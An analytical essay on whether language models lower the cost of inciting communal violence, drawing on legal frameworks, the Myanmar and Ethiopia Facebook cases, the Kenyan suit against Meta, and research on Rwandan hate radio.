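# Language models and the cost of inciting communal violence

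## What incitement is and how it can lead to an attack

In communal violence, attackers choose their victims for belonging to an ethnic, religious, national or similar group. It includes riots between religious communities, pogroms and genocides. Speeches, sermons, broadcasts, leaflets or forwarded videos usually come before the violence. Some of these are incitement, which is speech that urges an audience to discriminate against a group or attack it. Until recently, people had to write incitement themselves, in a language the audience understood.

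Generative AI has removed much of that labour. A language model is an AI system, trained on text, that writes, translates and converses. It brings the marginal cost of a message (the cost of producing one more) close to zero. Other systems do much the same for synthetic media, meaning images, audio or video that AI has made or altered. Whether cheaper messages lead to more violence depends on which part of the work was difficult before. A model helps someone a lot if they have a crowd and a grievance but can't write in the crowd's language, and hardly at all if they already have plenty of leaflets but nobody willing to act on them.

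There is some reason to think that a lack of inciting speech has seldom been what prevented attacks. *Countering Dangerous Speech, Protecting Free Speech*, the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's report on a 2014 expert seminar, points out that hateful speech is common and the mass violence associated with it is rare. This supports the claim only partly, since the right message in the right language at a tense moment may be much scarcer than hateful speech in general.

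Data from India, though rough, do not suggest a steady ratio between the amount of hateful talk and the number of riots. *‘Kill Two Million of Them’* (Jacob and Kanth, 2023) cites a count by the broadcaster NDTV of communal, casteist and violent statements by politicians and other public figures. The count rose by 490 per cent over the first four years of the government that took office in 2014. Official counts of communal riots fell in the later 2010s, although the number of riot victims rose by 22 per cent between 2017 and 2018, and media-reported hate crimes rose from eight in 2010 to 92 in 2018. The data are poor because the home ministry stopped releasing its annual riot figures and two independent trackers of hate crime went offline.

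### Hate speech, incitement and dehumanization

Hate speech is the most loosely defined of the terms. The United Nations, in *Understanding hate speech*, defines it as communication that attacks or demeans people because of their religion, ethnicity, nationality or another part of their identity. It adds that human rights law has no universal definition of the term.

Incitement differs from hate speech in that it aims to influence what the audience will do. A man who shouts an ethnic slur at a stranger on a bus has engaged in hate speech but may not have incited anyone. A calm warning that the families across the river are storing weapons can lead people to attack them even if it contains no insult.

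Dehumanization means describing or regarding members of a group as less than human, for example as vermin or disease. It is not in itself a call to action, but it can prepare people for one, because most people already believe that vermin and disease should be eliminated. The Dangerous Speech Project, a research group that Susan Benesch founded, nonetheless considers dehumanization neither necessary nor sufficient for speech to be dangerous. Its guide cites the psychologist Paul Bloom, who argues that cruelty often depends on seeing the victim as human, since only a human can feel humiliated. Counting animal comparisons is therefore a poor way to measure how much incitement is circulating.

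### Where the law draws the line

The Genocide Convention sets the highest legal threshold for incitement. Article III(c) makes "direct and public incitement to commit genocide" a crime, and the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court contains the same offence, as UNHCR's *Special considerations for hate speech* notes. A remark to a friend is not public, and a text that only gets people used to the idea of killing is hard to call direct. Coded language makes directness harder to judge. According to the Dangerous Speech Project, much of the trial over Rwanda's hate radio focused on ambiguous wording rather than open encouragement to kill.

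A ruling of 19 November 2026 shows how narrow the offence of incitement is. The International Court of Justice found, by nine votes to six, that Myanmar had committed genocide against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. But it also found, by 14 votes to one, that Myanmar had not directly and publicly incited private persons to commit genocide, according to *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained*, an unofficial guide to the judgment. Hate speech counted against Myanmar separately from incitement. The judgment, *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026), lists it among the factors relevant to inferring genocidal intent. Live Law's *Myanmar Committed Genocide Against Rohingyas* (2026) reports that, in the court's view, decades of discrimination and hate speech contributed to the genocidal acts.

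Article 20(2) of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights requires states to ban advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that amounts to incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence. It therefore covers incitement to harms short of genocide, including some that involve no violence. But limits on speech are supposed to remain exceptional, and courts needed a way to tell criminal incitement from speech that is only offensive. In October 2012, experts meeting in Morocco adopted the Rabat Plan of Action, whose English text is in the UN human rights office's *Informe anual de la Alta Comisionada de las Naciones Unidas* (2013).

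The plan contains a six-part test for criminal cases. A court considers:

- the social and political context at the time of the speech;
- the speaker's standing with the audience;
- intent, for which negligence and recklessness are not enough;
- content and form, including how provocative and direct the speech was;
- extent, which covers reach, frequency, quantity and whether the audience had the means to act;
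- likelihood, meaning a reasonable probability that the speech would succeed in producing action against the group, with imminence as part of the question.

Speech can be incitement even if no attack follows. Generative AI most obviously affects the extent of the speech, because it makes it cheaper to produce material frequently and in large quantities. Intent is harder to assess. OHCHR distinguishes advocacy from merely distributing material, so a frightened parent who forwards a fabricated video in good faith has probably not committed this offence, even though a forgery could spread mostly through such people.

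### Dangerous speech

Benesch, in *Dangerous speech*, dates the concept of dangerous speech to the early 2010s. It covers any form of expression, including pictures, that raises the risk that its audience will condone or join violence against another group. Benesch's aim was to prevent violence, and guilt matters less for that purpose. The category is broader than incitement because it includes speech that only prepares people for violence. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum also calls it narrower than hate speech, but the Dangerous Speech Project now describes the two as partly overlapping. The second description seems better, since a false alarm can be dangerous without being hateful.

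To judge how dangerous a message is, an analyst looks at five elements:

- The message: what it claims about the other group, openly or in code.
- The audience: whether fear, hardship or unresolved trauma has made people receptive.
- The context: past violence between the groups, competition over land or water, laws that already mark one group as inferior.
- The speaker: a politician, a cleric, a celebrity or a trusted relative. An anonymous source can also carry weight.
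- The medium: how many people it reaches, how often it repeats the claim, whether the audience trusts it or has any other source of news.

Incitement always requires only two things, an inflammatory message and a susceptible audience. Words that are harmless in one town can provoke violence in another, so the Dangerous Speech Project rejects the idea of a list of dangerous words and expects analysts to know the local language and history.

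The project has also collected five recurring message types, or "hallmarks". They include messages that dehumanize the target group, present it as contaminating the audience's culture or blood, or allege that it attacks the audience's women and girls. Another type calls members of the audience's own group traitors for being too sympathetic to the target group, so it doesn't need to mention the target group.

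The remaining type is the claim that the other group is about to attack. Scholars call it "accusation in a mirror", a phrase from an anonymous propaganda manual found in Butare, Rwanda, after the 1994 genocide. Its author advised accusing the enemy of the violence one's own side was planning. Nazi propagandists did the same when they accused Jews, who had no army, of plotting to kill all non-Jews. Dehumanization, such as comparing people to insects, makes killing them seem acceptable, but it takes a warning of imminent attack to make the killing look like self-defence. People who believe the warning will also pass it on without malice, to protect their families.

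Benesch built the framework from speech that came before outbreaks of mass violence, so it describes what those cases had in common. It does not show how often the same kind of speech, from the same kind of speaker, was not followed by violence. The project calls a finding of dangerousness an educated guess and says that one can almost never know that speech caused a particular attack.

All five elements can be identified in Kenya's presidential election of December 2007, some more clearly than others. The project's guide records messages, in radio broadcasts and talk among Kalenjin people, that likened the Kikuyu, a rival group, to weeds and to blemishes that had to be removed, which combines dehumanization with the theme of purity. The context was a vote marred by allegations of widespread fraud, in a country where ethnic clashes had also accompanied the elections of 1992 and 1997. The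 audience included many Kalenjin who had backed the losing side. Inciting messages spread through traditional media and by text message. The language used may also have mattered. More than one Kenyan told Benesch that they heard English or Kiswahili with their heads and their mother tongue with their hearts, though a few interviews are weak evidence. The speaker is the hardest element to identify, because it is often unclear who first wrote a forwarded text message.

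According to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum, more than 1,000 people died and more than half a million fled their homes. We can't tell from the five elements how many would have died without the broadcasts. Writing the messages also seems unlikely to have been an obstacle in Kenya, where the phrases were short, familiar and in the speakers' own language.

### From message to attack

Six things usually happen between a hostile idea and an attack by a crowd. Somebody produces a message, offers apparent proof of it and spreads it. Part of the audience becomes willing to attack, or to look away. Some of those people gather, and police or leaders fail to stop them. The order varies, and an army acting on command can skip some steps. But the sequence fits what Jacob and Kanth describe in India's large riots: hate rhetoric intensifies along old religious divisions, rumours frighten people,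 there is a trigger, sometimes staged, such as the desecration of a temple or mosque, and local criminal networks bring people out.

A language model can do nearly all the work of producing the message. It can draft a text, translate it, and reword one claim in hundreds of ways for different readers. It tends to do this less well in low-resource languages, which have little digital text for training and testing AI. Many developers train their models to refuse such requests, but anyone with suitable hardware can run an open-weight model, one whose parameters can be downloaded, without the developer's supervision.

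Apparent proof is material that makes the claim look like fact, such as a photograph, recording or video of the alleged crime. In 2017, a clip that seemed to show a child being kidnapped spread across India on WhatsApp. Someone had taken it from a Pakistani charity's awareness film and cut the ending, in which the child comes back safely. The Dangerous Speech Project reports that mobs killed 33 people in India between January 2017 and July 2018 as such rumours circulated. The mobs were hunting supposed kidnappers rather than one religious or ethnic group, so this is a borderline case of communal violence. The forgery needed only basic editing, but it also needed an existing film that fit the rumour. A forger no longer needs such a film, because synthetic media tools can generate the scene or voice.

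Getting a post widely seen is harder than publishing it. A model with the right tools can run accounts, publish on a schedule and reply to comments, but it can't give those accounts an audience that trusts them. In November 2017, Jayda Fransen of Britain First, a British far-right group, had about 53,000 followers on Twitter. Donald Trump, who had over 42 million, reposted a series of violent videos that Fransen had shared, including one with a false caption blaming a Muslim migrant. His reposts probably spread the videos further than thousands of automated posts from unknown accounts would have.

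An attack also requires people who are willing to take part. Even in very large episodes, only a small share of people, usually young men, carry out the violence, while many more condone it. A language model can talk with one person for hours, answer their doubts and adapt its arguments to their fears. Experiments are needed to test whether such conversations make people more hostile. A chatbot can't influence some motives, such as the fear of being punished by one's own side for staying at home.

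Gathering means getting enough people to one place at one time, often with weapons. A model can write the announcement, translate it and track who has answered, but it has no standing in the neighbourhood. Local networks organised the Indian riots, and people still had to deal with those networks the next day.

The last step depends almost entirely on people in office. Synthetic media could confuse a response, for instance with a forged statement in a police chief's voice, but commanders decide whether to send officers, and politicians decide whether inciters face any consequences. Jacob and Kanth give the example of an Indian member of parliament who was on record in 2016 linking an end to terrorism with an end to Islam, and became a minister the following year. According to *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained*, the International Court of Justice found that Myanmar breached its duty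 to prevent genocide because it did nothing to hold back civilians who joined the attacks. Participants in the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's seminar concluded that influential leaders can deter an outbreak of violence, or quell one that has already begun, by firmly rejecting violence.

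## How incitement spread on social media in Myanmar and Ethiopia

People used Facebook to incite ethnic violence in Myanmar and Ethiopia before language models could have done much of the writing. The two cases therefore give some idea of how much labor, time and money incitement took when people did it by hand, and of what else the inciters needed. In Myanmar, the army ran a covert operation with hundreds of staff for several years. In Ethiopia, the best-documented killing came about three weeks after the first post against the victim, and no staff or budget appears in the published accounts.

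### The army's covert operation in Myanmar

On 25 August 2017 the Arakan Rohingya Salvation Army, an armed group, carried out attacks in Rakhine State in western Myanmar. Myanmar's army responded with what it called clearance operations. Soldiers burned villages and killed and raped civilians, and more than 700,000 Rohingya fled to Bangladesh. These operations were central to the International Court of Justice's genocide ruling in November 2026.

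The army's campaign on Facebook had begun years earlier. It was an influence operation, an organised and usually covert effort to shape what an audience believes or does. *A Genocide Incited on Facebook, With Posts From Myanmar’s Military* (Mozur, 2018), a New York Times investigation, gives the fullest account of its staffing. Five people, who asked for anonymity because they feared for their safety, said the campaign went back about five years and involved as many as 700 people. The staff worked in shifts from bases in the foothills near Naypyidaw, the capital, and all but the top leaders had to leave their phones at the door.

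The figure of 700 people comes from unnamed sources, though Facebook confirmed many of the campaign's details. *The Role of Social Media in Fomenting Violence* (Rio 2020) suggests that the military and the main Buddhist nationalist organisation may have had only a few hundred people working full time on social media. None of these accounts gives a budget. If the army had kept all 700 people on the job for five years, it would have used 3,500 person-years of labour, but that is an upper limit and the true figure is probably much lower.

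Much of that labour went into building an audience. According to the New York Times, the teams first set up pages that looked like news outlets or fan pages for pop stars, models and a beauty queen, and built large followings for them. They also took over the page of a wounded army sniper who had become a national hero, and ran a popular blog with no outward ties to the military. Once these channels had an audience, the teams used them to spread false news and lurid photographs, including pictures of corpses passed off as victims of massacres by Rohingya. Troll accounts shared the posts, shouted down critics and stirred up arguments in the comments. Officers also had to gather intelligence on popular accounts. Morale was low among some staff, partly because they had to spread rumours they knew to be baseless about Aung San Suu Kyi, the civilian leader.

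In March 2024, the Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar (IIMM), a UN body that collects evidence for criminal prosecutions, published firmer evidence about the pages. Its *Anti-Rohingya Hate Speech on Facebook* covers 43 pages that Facebook had removed in August 2018, six for involvement in human rights violations and 37 for concealing who ran them. Investigators read posts from July to December 2017 and compared who had created and run each page and where the posts came from. The pages often shared creators, administrators or editors, and their posts often came from the same internet addresses. Identical material appeared on several pages, sometimes within minutes. The IIMM concluded that the pages formed a single network with clear ties to the military. Facebook had announced in 2020 that it was handing over data it had preserved, which is probably how investigators could see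 who ran the pages.

The IIMM counted 10,485 items of hate speech on the 43 pages, according to The Star's *Myanmar army behind Facebook pages spewing hate speech* (2024). Over 184 days, that is about 57 a day across the network, or between one and two per page. The pages often repeated one another's material, so the number of separate texts was lower. A few people could write that much in a working day. The 43 pages were only part of the operation. Rio counts 593 pages, 32 groups and 226 accounts that Facebook removed in four rounds in 2018 and 2019. Even so, writing hateful posts is unlikely to have occupied most of the several hundred people involved. A language model would have saved the army some work, perhaps more on the celebrity gossip and comment threads than on the hate speech.

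In April 2020 Facebook removed another covert network, which it attributed to members of the Myanmar police. According to DFRLab's *Inauthentic anti-Rohingya Facebook assets in Myanmar removed* (2020), many of the network's pages and accounts had stirred up hostility toward the Rohingya before, during and after the 2017 operations.

The most important producer of incitement outside the state was Ma Ba Tha, a Buddhist nationalist organisation led by monks. It reportedly had more than 100,000 members, and it had branches at township level. Rio describes a dedicated social media committee, regular training for members and secret Facebook groups for coordination. Wirathu, one of its leading monks, wrote books and preached long before he had a Facebook page, but he told an interviewer in 2016 that not many people would have known his opinions without the internet. His account posted one of the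 more expensive documented items, a six-minute film re-enacting the rape and murder of a Buddhist woman in 2012. The film had over 120,000 views and 8,000 shares before Facebook took it down, and supporters kept re-uploading it.

### Cheap phones and borrowed trust

Spreading a message in Myanmar used to be expensive. Under military rule and for some years afterwards, propagandists relied on pamphlets, magazines, DVDs and sermons. Then two foreign phone companies entered the market in 2014, and the price of a SIM card fell from about $200, more than an average household spent in a month, to about $1.50. Phone shops sold handsets with Facebook already installed. For a time in 2016 and 2017, people could use a basic version of Facebook without paying for data. Facebook had about 18 million active users in Myanmar by August 2017, in a country of 53 million, and many of them thought it was the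 whole internet.

Distribution became nearly free in Myanmar several years before generative AI made writing nearly free. Rio argues that Facebook let the army and Ma Ba Tha reach many people quickly, and target them, at little or no cost. Both bought advertisements aimed at people by age, location or interest, and appear to have used township-level groups to address very local audiences.

Communal violence broke out in Myanmar before cheap phones were common. Buddhists and Rohingya rioted in Rakhine in 2012, when, according to Reuters, 1.1 per cent of the population used the internet, and people died in anti-Muslim violence in Meiktila in 2013. The few people online could have spread news further by word of mouth, as people in Myanmar commonly share information with family and friends. Still, older and more expensive media must have been enough for some outbreaks.

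Gaining followers was harder than getting bandwidth. By the end of 2017, the official page of the commander-in-chief, Min Aung Hlaing, had over 1.3 million followers, and his office's page had over 2.7 million. Wirathu had more than 400,000. The entertainment pages that Facebook linked to the army in October 2018 had 1.3 million in total. The army could draw on its own standing to attract followers to the official pages, but for the entertainment pages it relied on the appeal of singers and soldiers, which took time.

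A dangerous message can be very short. In September 2017, while the army was driving out the Rohingya, two rumours spread across Myanmar on Facebook Messenger. One warned Buddhists that Muslims would attack on 11 September, and the other warned Muslims that Buddhist nationalists would move against them the same day. Each was a few sentences long and asked the reader to pass it on. Two of Mozur's sources said that the army's intelligence arm had spread both through widely followed accounts posing as news sites and fan pages. Rio writes that civil society groups suspected the same, and that posts on other pages made the rumours look credible by referring to them.

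These false warnings of an attack spread through trusted channels to a receptive audience during a war, when the country was on edge. Yet neither Mozur nor Rio records an outbreak of violence that followed. The wording was clearly adequate, but a local trigger or people ready to organise a crowd may have been missing.

### What failed to stop it

Facebook was warned repeatedly about Myanmar. Activists from a Myanmar civil society group briefed its executives in Baku in November 2012 and in Bali in October 2013, and later emailed to ask how to get dangerous posts reviewed. The executives never responded, according to the Myanmar Internet Project's *Facebook and the Rohingya Crisis* (2022). In July 2014, after a rumour on Facebook set off deadly riots in Mandalay, the government tried to reach the company, failed, and blocked the platform. Two outside experts gave talks at Facebook's California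 headquarters in 2015 about the anti-Muslim material on the site, and one of them left thinking the company would act.

Facebook had very few reviewers who could read Burmese. Stecklow (2018) reported in a Reuters investigation, *Why Facebook is losing the war on hate speech in Myanmar*, that the company's only Burmese-speaking reviewer in 2014 was a contractor in Dublin. In 2015 there were about four for 7.3 million active users, or roughly one for every 1.8 million. By June 2018, ten months after the clearance operations began, an outsourced team in Kuala Lumpur had about 60 people reviewing Myanmar content, or around one for every 300,000 users. Former reviewers told Reuters that they sometimes had a few seconds to judge a post and were trained to leave it up if in doubt.

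Software did not make up for the shortage. Most computers in Myanmar displayed Burmese with a font called Zawgyi instead of Unicode, the international standard for encoding text, which made it harder for automated systems to recognise words. Facebook's translation feature turned one open call to kill Muslims into an English sentence about a rainbow, though the company said it used a different system to detect hate speech. In May 2017, Facebook tried the simple method of removing posts that contained a common anti-Muslim slur, but it also removed harmless posts because the same letters form part of the Burmese words for chickpea and chair.

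Reporting a post was also slow. Activists told Reuters about a picture of an aid worker in Rakhine with a caption calling the person a traitor. After six weeks of complaints, a Facebook employee explained that reviewers had rejected the report because it concerned the photograph and not the text above it. Rio found that Facebook usually took more than 48 hours to remove a post, by which time the post had already had its effect, and that banned users could return under the same name and photograph. Wirathu created at least three profiles in succession before Facebook banned him permanently in January 2018.

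Facebook later accepted much of this criticism. It paid Business for Social Responsibility (BSR), a non-profit consultancy, to assess its effect on human rights in Myanmar, and BSR kept editorial control. BSR interviewed 60 people there between May and September 2018. In *An Independent Assessment of the Human Rights Impact of Facebook in Myanmar*, Warofka (2018) wrote for Facebook that the company agreed with BSR that it had not done enough before 2018 to stop people using the platform to incite violence offline. Warofka also reported that Facebook now had 99 native speakers of Myanmar's languages reviewing posts. In the third quarter of 2018, it acted on about 64,000 items of hate speech in Myanmar and found 63 per cent of them before anyone reported them, up from 13 per cent in the last quarter of 2017, during the exodus of the Rohingya.

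These percentages don't measure how much hate speech Facebook missed altogether. But they rose steeply within a year, once the company had hired people and built tools for Burmese, which suggests that it had failed earlier largely because it chose to spend too little. For years, inciters in Myanmar needed almost no money or effort to avoid moderation, because there was hardly any.

It is doubtful how well Facebook's moderation works now. Human Rights Myanmar, a local advocacy group, tracked 232 hateful Facebook posts found between August 2025 and July 2026 that it judged serious enough for international law to allow or require restrictions. Over half were gone within a month, for reasons the group could not determine. It then reported the remaining 100 through ordinary user accounts, and Facebook accepted three of the reports. Appeals got a few more posts removed, but over a third of the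 original 232 stayed up. The sample isn't representative, and it excluded the most dangerous posts, which the group reported immediately. Explicit calls for imminent physical harm were very rare in the sample. Most posts mocked, dehumanized or criminalized a whole group, which is hard to catch for a reviewer or filter that looks mainly for threats.

### What the posts did and did not cause in Myanmar

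In Myanmar, thousands of hateful posts appeared on Facebook, and the army ran much of the network that spread them. Its pages had millions of followers. Dawn (2024), citing findings by the UN's Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar, reports that the campaign continued while soldiers were burning Rohingya villages. Facebook knew of the problem from 2012 but did little about it until 2018. In August 2018, the UN Fact-Finding Mission on Myanmar cited a post in which Min Aung Hlaing, the army's commander-in-chief, called the presence of the Rohingya an old problem that earlier governments had left unfinished. Irving (2018), in *‘The Role of Social Media is Significant’*, notes that the mission used the post to support its findings that the military had planned the operations and had genocidal intent.

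The mission was cautious about how many attacks the posts caused. In March 2018 its chair, Marzuki Darusman, spoke of social media's "determining role", Time reported. In its final report, the mission used a weaker word, calling the role significant. It described Facebook as a useful instrument for people who wanted to spread hate, and the company's response as "slow and ineffective" (quoted in Euronews, 2018). The mission asked for an independent and thorough examination of how far posts and messages had led to real discrimination and violence, and regretted that Facebook would not provide data on the spread of hate speech in the country.

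Such an examination would be especially difficult for 2017, because soldiers acting under orders did most of the killing. They may have absorbed the propaganda like everyone else, but the army could assemble them without Facebook. Rio thinks it is hard to tie the events in northern Rakhine to individual posts, and argues instead that years of campaigning created an environment in which the army could act. The evidence for this is that people in Myanmar overwhelmingly backed the army's use of force, often on the basis of stories they had read on Facebook. The argument is plausible, but it doesn't tell us whether a more hostile public reaction would have restrained the generals. They had ruled the country for decades without much regard for public opinion, and under the 2008 constitution they still controlled the army, police and border guards.

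The 2014 riots in Mandalay offer a more direct link between a post and a crowd, since they followed a particular rumour. But the rumour came after two years of riots elsewhere and a national campaign by Buddhist monks, so it could have triggered the violence without being enough to cause it on its own.

Amnesty International (2022) argued that Facebook's recommendation algorithms, which decide what each user sees next, had actively promoted hatred of the Rohingya because posts that provoke strong reactions keep people on the platform. It concluded that the volume of this material created a significant risk of violence offline. Irving had made a similar argument in 2018, citing reports that posts appealing to anger, fear and tribal feeling did better on Facebook and became more visible.

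If this is right, the company gave the army part of its distribution for free, and the most hateful posts may have spread furthest. The mechanism is plausible, but the size of its effect in Myanmar is unknown because outsiders cannot see what the algorithm showed to whom. Human Rights Myanmar had the same problem in 2026. It could report only that new accounts were quickly recommended discriminatory posts after being used to search for terms related to the groups concerned.

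*Beyond Hate Speech and Misinformation* (2024), an article in the *Journal of Genocide Research*, objects instead that most accounts of Facebook's role look only at content that describes the Rohingya negatively. It argues that such content deserves a response whether or not it causes violence, but that an inquiry into causes has to cover a wider range of conduct and content. The sniper's page may be an example. Posts about a brave soldier's daily life contain no hate speech, and no reviewer would have removed them, but they built admiration for the army and an audience for what came later.

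### The killing of Meareg Amare in Ethiopia

The war in Tigray, Ethiopia's northernmost region, began in November 2020 and formally ended with a truce in November 2022. The truce has since collapsed. The federal government and its allies, including forces from the neighbouring Amhara region, fought the Tigray People's Liberation Front (TPLF), the party that had governed Tigray. Suspicion of the TPLF easily spread to Tigrayans in general, including those living outside Tigray.

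Meareg Amare taught chemistry at the university in Bahir Dar, the capital of the Amhara region. In October 2021, a Facebook post that identified him as Tigrayan and alleged links with the TPLF went viral. Goldberg (2026) reports in *Facebook Posts ‘Led To My Dad’s Murder’* that Facebook users falsely presented him as a supporter and funder of Tigrayan fighters and published his university department and home address. Drawing on a 2023 Amnesty International report, Gathimba (2026) writes in *Meta Returns to Kenya’s High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* that some commenters compared him to a snake and called him a threat to the Amhara, while others complained that the posts would only warn him and urged people to hurry.

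On 3 November 2021, three weeks after the first inciting post, a group of men followed Abrham Meareg's father home from the university and shot him dead outside his house. Meareg says that he repeatedly asked Facebook to take the posts down and that the company did nothing, according to *What could Meta’s US settlement mean around the world* (2026), an article carried by the news site Mizo News.

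This material took little effort to make. It consisted of an accusation, some personal details, and comments from people fluent in the language. A model could have written the accusation in a second, but a person could have done it in a few minutes. Beyond the accusation, the posts singled out one man from a large population and gave directions for finding him. Somebody had to know who he was, or care enough to find out, and then a platform had to show the information to people willing to use it.

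The link between posts and killing is closer here than in Myanmar, because the posts named the victim and he was killed soon afterwards. It is still an inference, since the published accounts don't establish that the gunmen had seen the posts. Colleagues or neighbours could have told them where a well-known professor worked and lived, and he might have been in danger in Bahir Dar during that war even if nobody had written about him. Amnesty International's 2023 report nonetheless held that Meta, Facebook's parent company, had contributed to abuses against Tigrayans. A company can contribute to a risk in this sense even if nobody can say which deaths would not have happened otherwise.

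As in Myanmar, Facebook mattered more because people had few alternatives. In December 2021 its Oversight Board, which Meta funds to review moderation decisions, noted that Ethiopian media carried little or no coverage of the areas affected by the conflict and that Ethiopians used Facebook to share news of it. The company had warning here too. Nearly a year before the war, David Kaye, then the UN's expert on freedom of expression, urged social media companies to give Ethiopian civil society groups a fast way to report dangerous content. According to Gathimba, Facebook preferred "soft actions" to removing hateful posts, to avoid lowering a measure of user interaction that it was trying to raise. Ethiopian organisations in its trusted partner programme, which is supposed to give local experts a faster route to the company, complained of complacency. One said that Facebook staff had responded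 to a report by saying they were not arbiters of truth.

Language barriers made moderation worse. Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee who leaked internal documents, told the British Parliament in October 2021 that Facebook's safety systems supported two of Ethiopia's six major languages. Rio's point about Myanmar's minority languages applies equally to Tigrinya or Oromo wherever the company has no working filter, because enforcement then depends almost entirely on users and local groups to report posts and on moderators who can read them. In a war that divides people partly along language lines, the people best placed to report a threat may be unable to read it, or may agree with it.

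Amharic, the most widely used language in Ethiopian public life, was only slightly better served. In 2022 the campaign group Global Witness submitted twelve advertisements in Amharic to Facebook, using text from real posts that contained hate speech and calls for violence. Facebook approved all twelve. When Global Witness told the company, Meta replied that the advertisements should not have passed and that it had invested heavily in safety in Ethiopia. Global Witness then submitted two more, and Facebook approved those as well. The group withdrew all the advertisements before they ran. It had carried out a similar test in Burmese a few months earlier, and Strangio (2022) reported in *Facebook Fails to Detect Hate Speech Against Rohingya, Report Claims* that the company was still missing calls to violence against the Rohingya.

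Global Witness tested a small sample of fourteen advertisements and chose obvious cases, which a filter should catch. Facebook also checks advertisements before they appear, which it generally does not do with ordinary posts. The result suggests that in 2022 someone inciting violence in Amharic did not need to disguise the message.

### The case against Meta in Kenya

On 14 December 2022 Abrham Meareg sued Meta in Kenya's High Court. The other petitioners are Fisseha Tekle, an Ethiopian legal adviser at Amnesty International whom posts had falsely called a TPLF agent, and the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan constitutional law organisation. Tekle says he cannot safely return to Ethiopia. The petitioners argue that Facebook's recommendation systems prioritised and promoted inciting content during the war, according to Amnesty International's *Kenya* (2024). They want, among other things, a $2.4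 billion restitution fund for victims, according to allAfrica's *Kenya*.

So far, Meta has mainly disputed whether a Kenyan court may hear the case. It argued that it is not registered in Kenya and that the dispute was about a contract, Facebook's terms of service, which require such disputes to be heard in US courts. In response, the petitioners relied on the moderators' location. Sama, a contractor, had reviewed Facebook content in Nairobi, including content from Ethiopia, and was still doing so when they filed. Meta told the court that Sama stopped this work in March 2023.

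On 3 April 2025 Justice Lawrence Mugambi ruled that Kenyan courts had jurisdiction because of the review centre in Nairobi. He also held that the case raised substantial questions about fundamental rights and sent it to the Chief Justice to appoint a bench with an uneven number of judges. Meta asked for permission to appeal and continued to seek dismissal, according to Amnesty International's *Meta can be sued in Kenya for role in Ethiopia conflict* (2025). A Meta spokesperson did not immediately comment on the ruling when The Star's *Meta can be sued in Kenya over posts related to Ethiopia violence* (2025) appeared. In response to wider criticism, Meta has said that it invests heavily in moderation and works with partners who know the local languages and conditions.

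By August 2026, nearly four years after the filing, no court had heard the substance of the case. The High Court set a hearing for 12 November 2026, but only on whether the petitioners may add new evidence, which Meta opposes. The April 2025 ruling decided where the petitioners can sue, but not whether Facebook's algorithms promoted the posts about Meareg Amare or whether the posts led to his death. A trial could force Meta to disclose internal records about the algorithms' role, which would be better evidence than anything outsiders now have.

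### Which inputs were scarce

The table shows what the people behind the incitement had plenty of and what was scarce. The Myanmar column covers the army's campaign up to 2017. The Ethiopian column is weaker evidence because it rests largely on one killing.

| Input | Myanmar | Ethiopia |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile messages in the local language | Plentiful. The army and the monks had native writers and reused the same texts. | Plentiful. A short accusation and readers' comments were enough. |
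| Apparent proof | Mostly cheap, as with mislabelled photographs of corpses. The filmed re-enactment took more work. | Hardly needed. People acted on, or at least spread, an allegation without proof. |
| Means of distribution | Scarce until about 2014, then nearly free. | Plentiful, through Facebook. |
| An audience that trusted the source | Scarce for the covert pages, which took years and many staff to build up. Plentiful for the army's leaders and well-known monks. | Unclear. The post went viral, but the accounts don't explain whose following carried it. |
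| Knowledge of whom to attack and where | Plentiful. The army attacked whole villages. | Scarce. The posts supplied a name, a workplace and an address. |
| People ready to kill | Plentiful in 2017, since soldiers acted under orders. Less certain for riots between civilians. | Probably available in wartime Bahir Dar, though a small group was enough. |
| Ways around moderation | Plentiful. Facebook had few reviewers who could read Burmese and let banned users return. | Plentiful. Filters missed open incitement in Amharic, and other languages had less protection. |

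## How much propaganda has added to violence

The records from Myanmar and Ethiopia show what people posted, but not how many attacks would have happened without the posts. Economists and political scientists have tried to estimate this for a few other places by comparing towns that happened to be exposed to more propaganda with towns exposed to less. By the best-known estimate, about a tenth of the participants in the Rwandan genocide took part because of one radio station.

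### Why cause is hard to establish

Propagandists aim at people who are likely to listen, and those people often live where violence was likely anyway. If a town with more hate radio also has more attacks, the radio may have caused them, or the station may have aimed at a town that was already close to violence. The violence may also come first, because an attack gives people something to post about. A single event can also increase both propaganda and violence. After the mass harassment of women in Cologne at New Year 2016, anti-refugee posts and attacks on refugees both rose across Germany, and both might have risen even if no attacker had read a post.

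These problems can also make propaganda look less powerful than it is. The founders of Rwanda's hate radio put their main transmitter on a mountain in the northwest, where their political allies were strongest. But fewer Tutsi, the targets of the genocide, lived in the north, and the rebel army that ended the killing advanced from there. A simple comparison of regions could therefore have made the radio look harmless.

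Because researchers cannot randomly assign incitement to towns, they look for something that changed people's exposure to propaganda and had no other connection with violence, such as a hill that blocked a signal or a fault in Facebook's servers.

### Hate radio in Rwanda

In April 1994, after the assassination of Rwanda's president, Hutu extremists seized the government and began to exterminate the Tutsi minority. Soldiers, militias and ordinary civilians killed at least 500,000 Tutsi by late July. Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM), which Hutu hardliners had founded the year before, broadcast throughout. Its presenters called Tutsi cockroaches and described killing them as self-defence. They also told listeners that the new government would not punish killers and that Hutu who refused to take part would count as accomplices of the enemy.

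Rwanda is so hilly that two nearby villages can have very different radio reception. Yanagizawa-Drott (2014), in *Propaganda and Conflict*, used these differences to estimate how much the radio station RTLM added to the violence. Radio engineering software and a digital map of the terrain predicted how much of each village could receive the station. The paper measured violence by the number of people local courts later prosecuted for taking part. About 77,000 were prosecuted for organised violence, mostly by militias, and 433,000 for violence by individuals outside those groups. The analysis covered 1,065 of the country's 1,513 villages.

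It compared villages within the same commune, the administrative unit above the village, and adjusted for distance from the transmitter, altitude and the ruggedness of the land. Most of the remaining difference in reception came from whether a hill happened to stand between the village and the transmitter. In simplified form, the model was:

log(participants) = β × share of village with reception + adjustments + commune effect

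The estimates of β ranged from 0.48 to 0.53, which means that a village with full reception had 62 to 69 per cent more participants than one with none. Few villages were at either extreme. A more typical difference in reception, one standard deviation, was associated with 12 to 13 per cent more participants.

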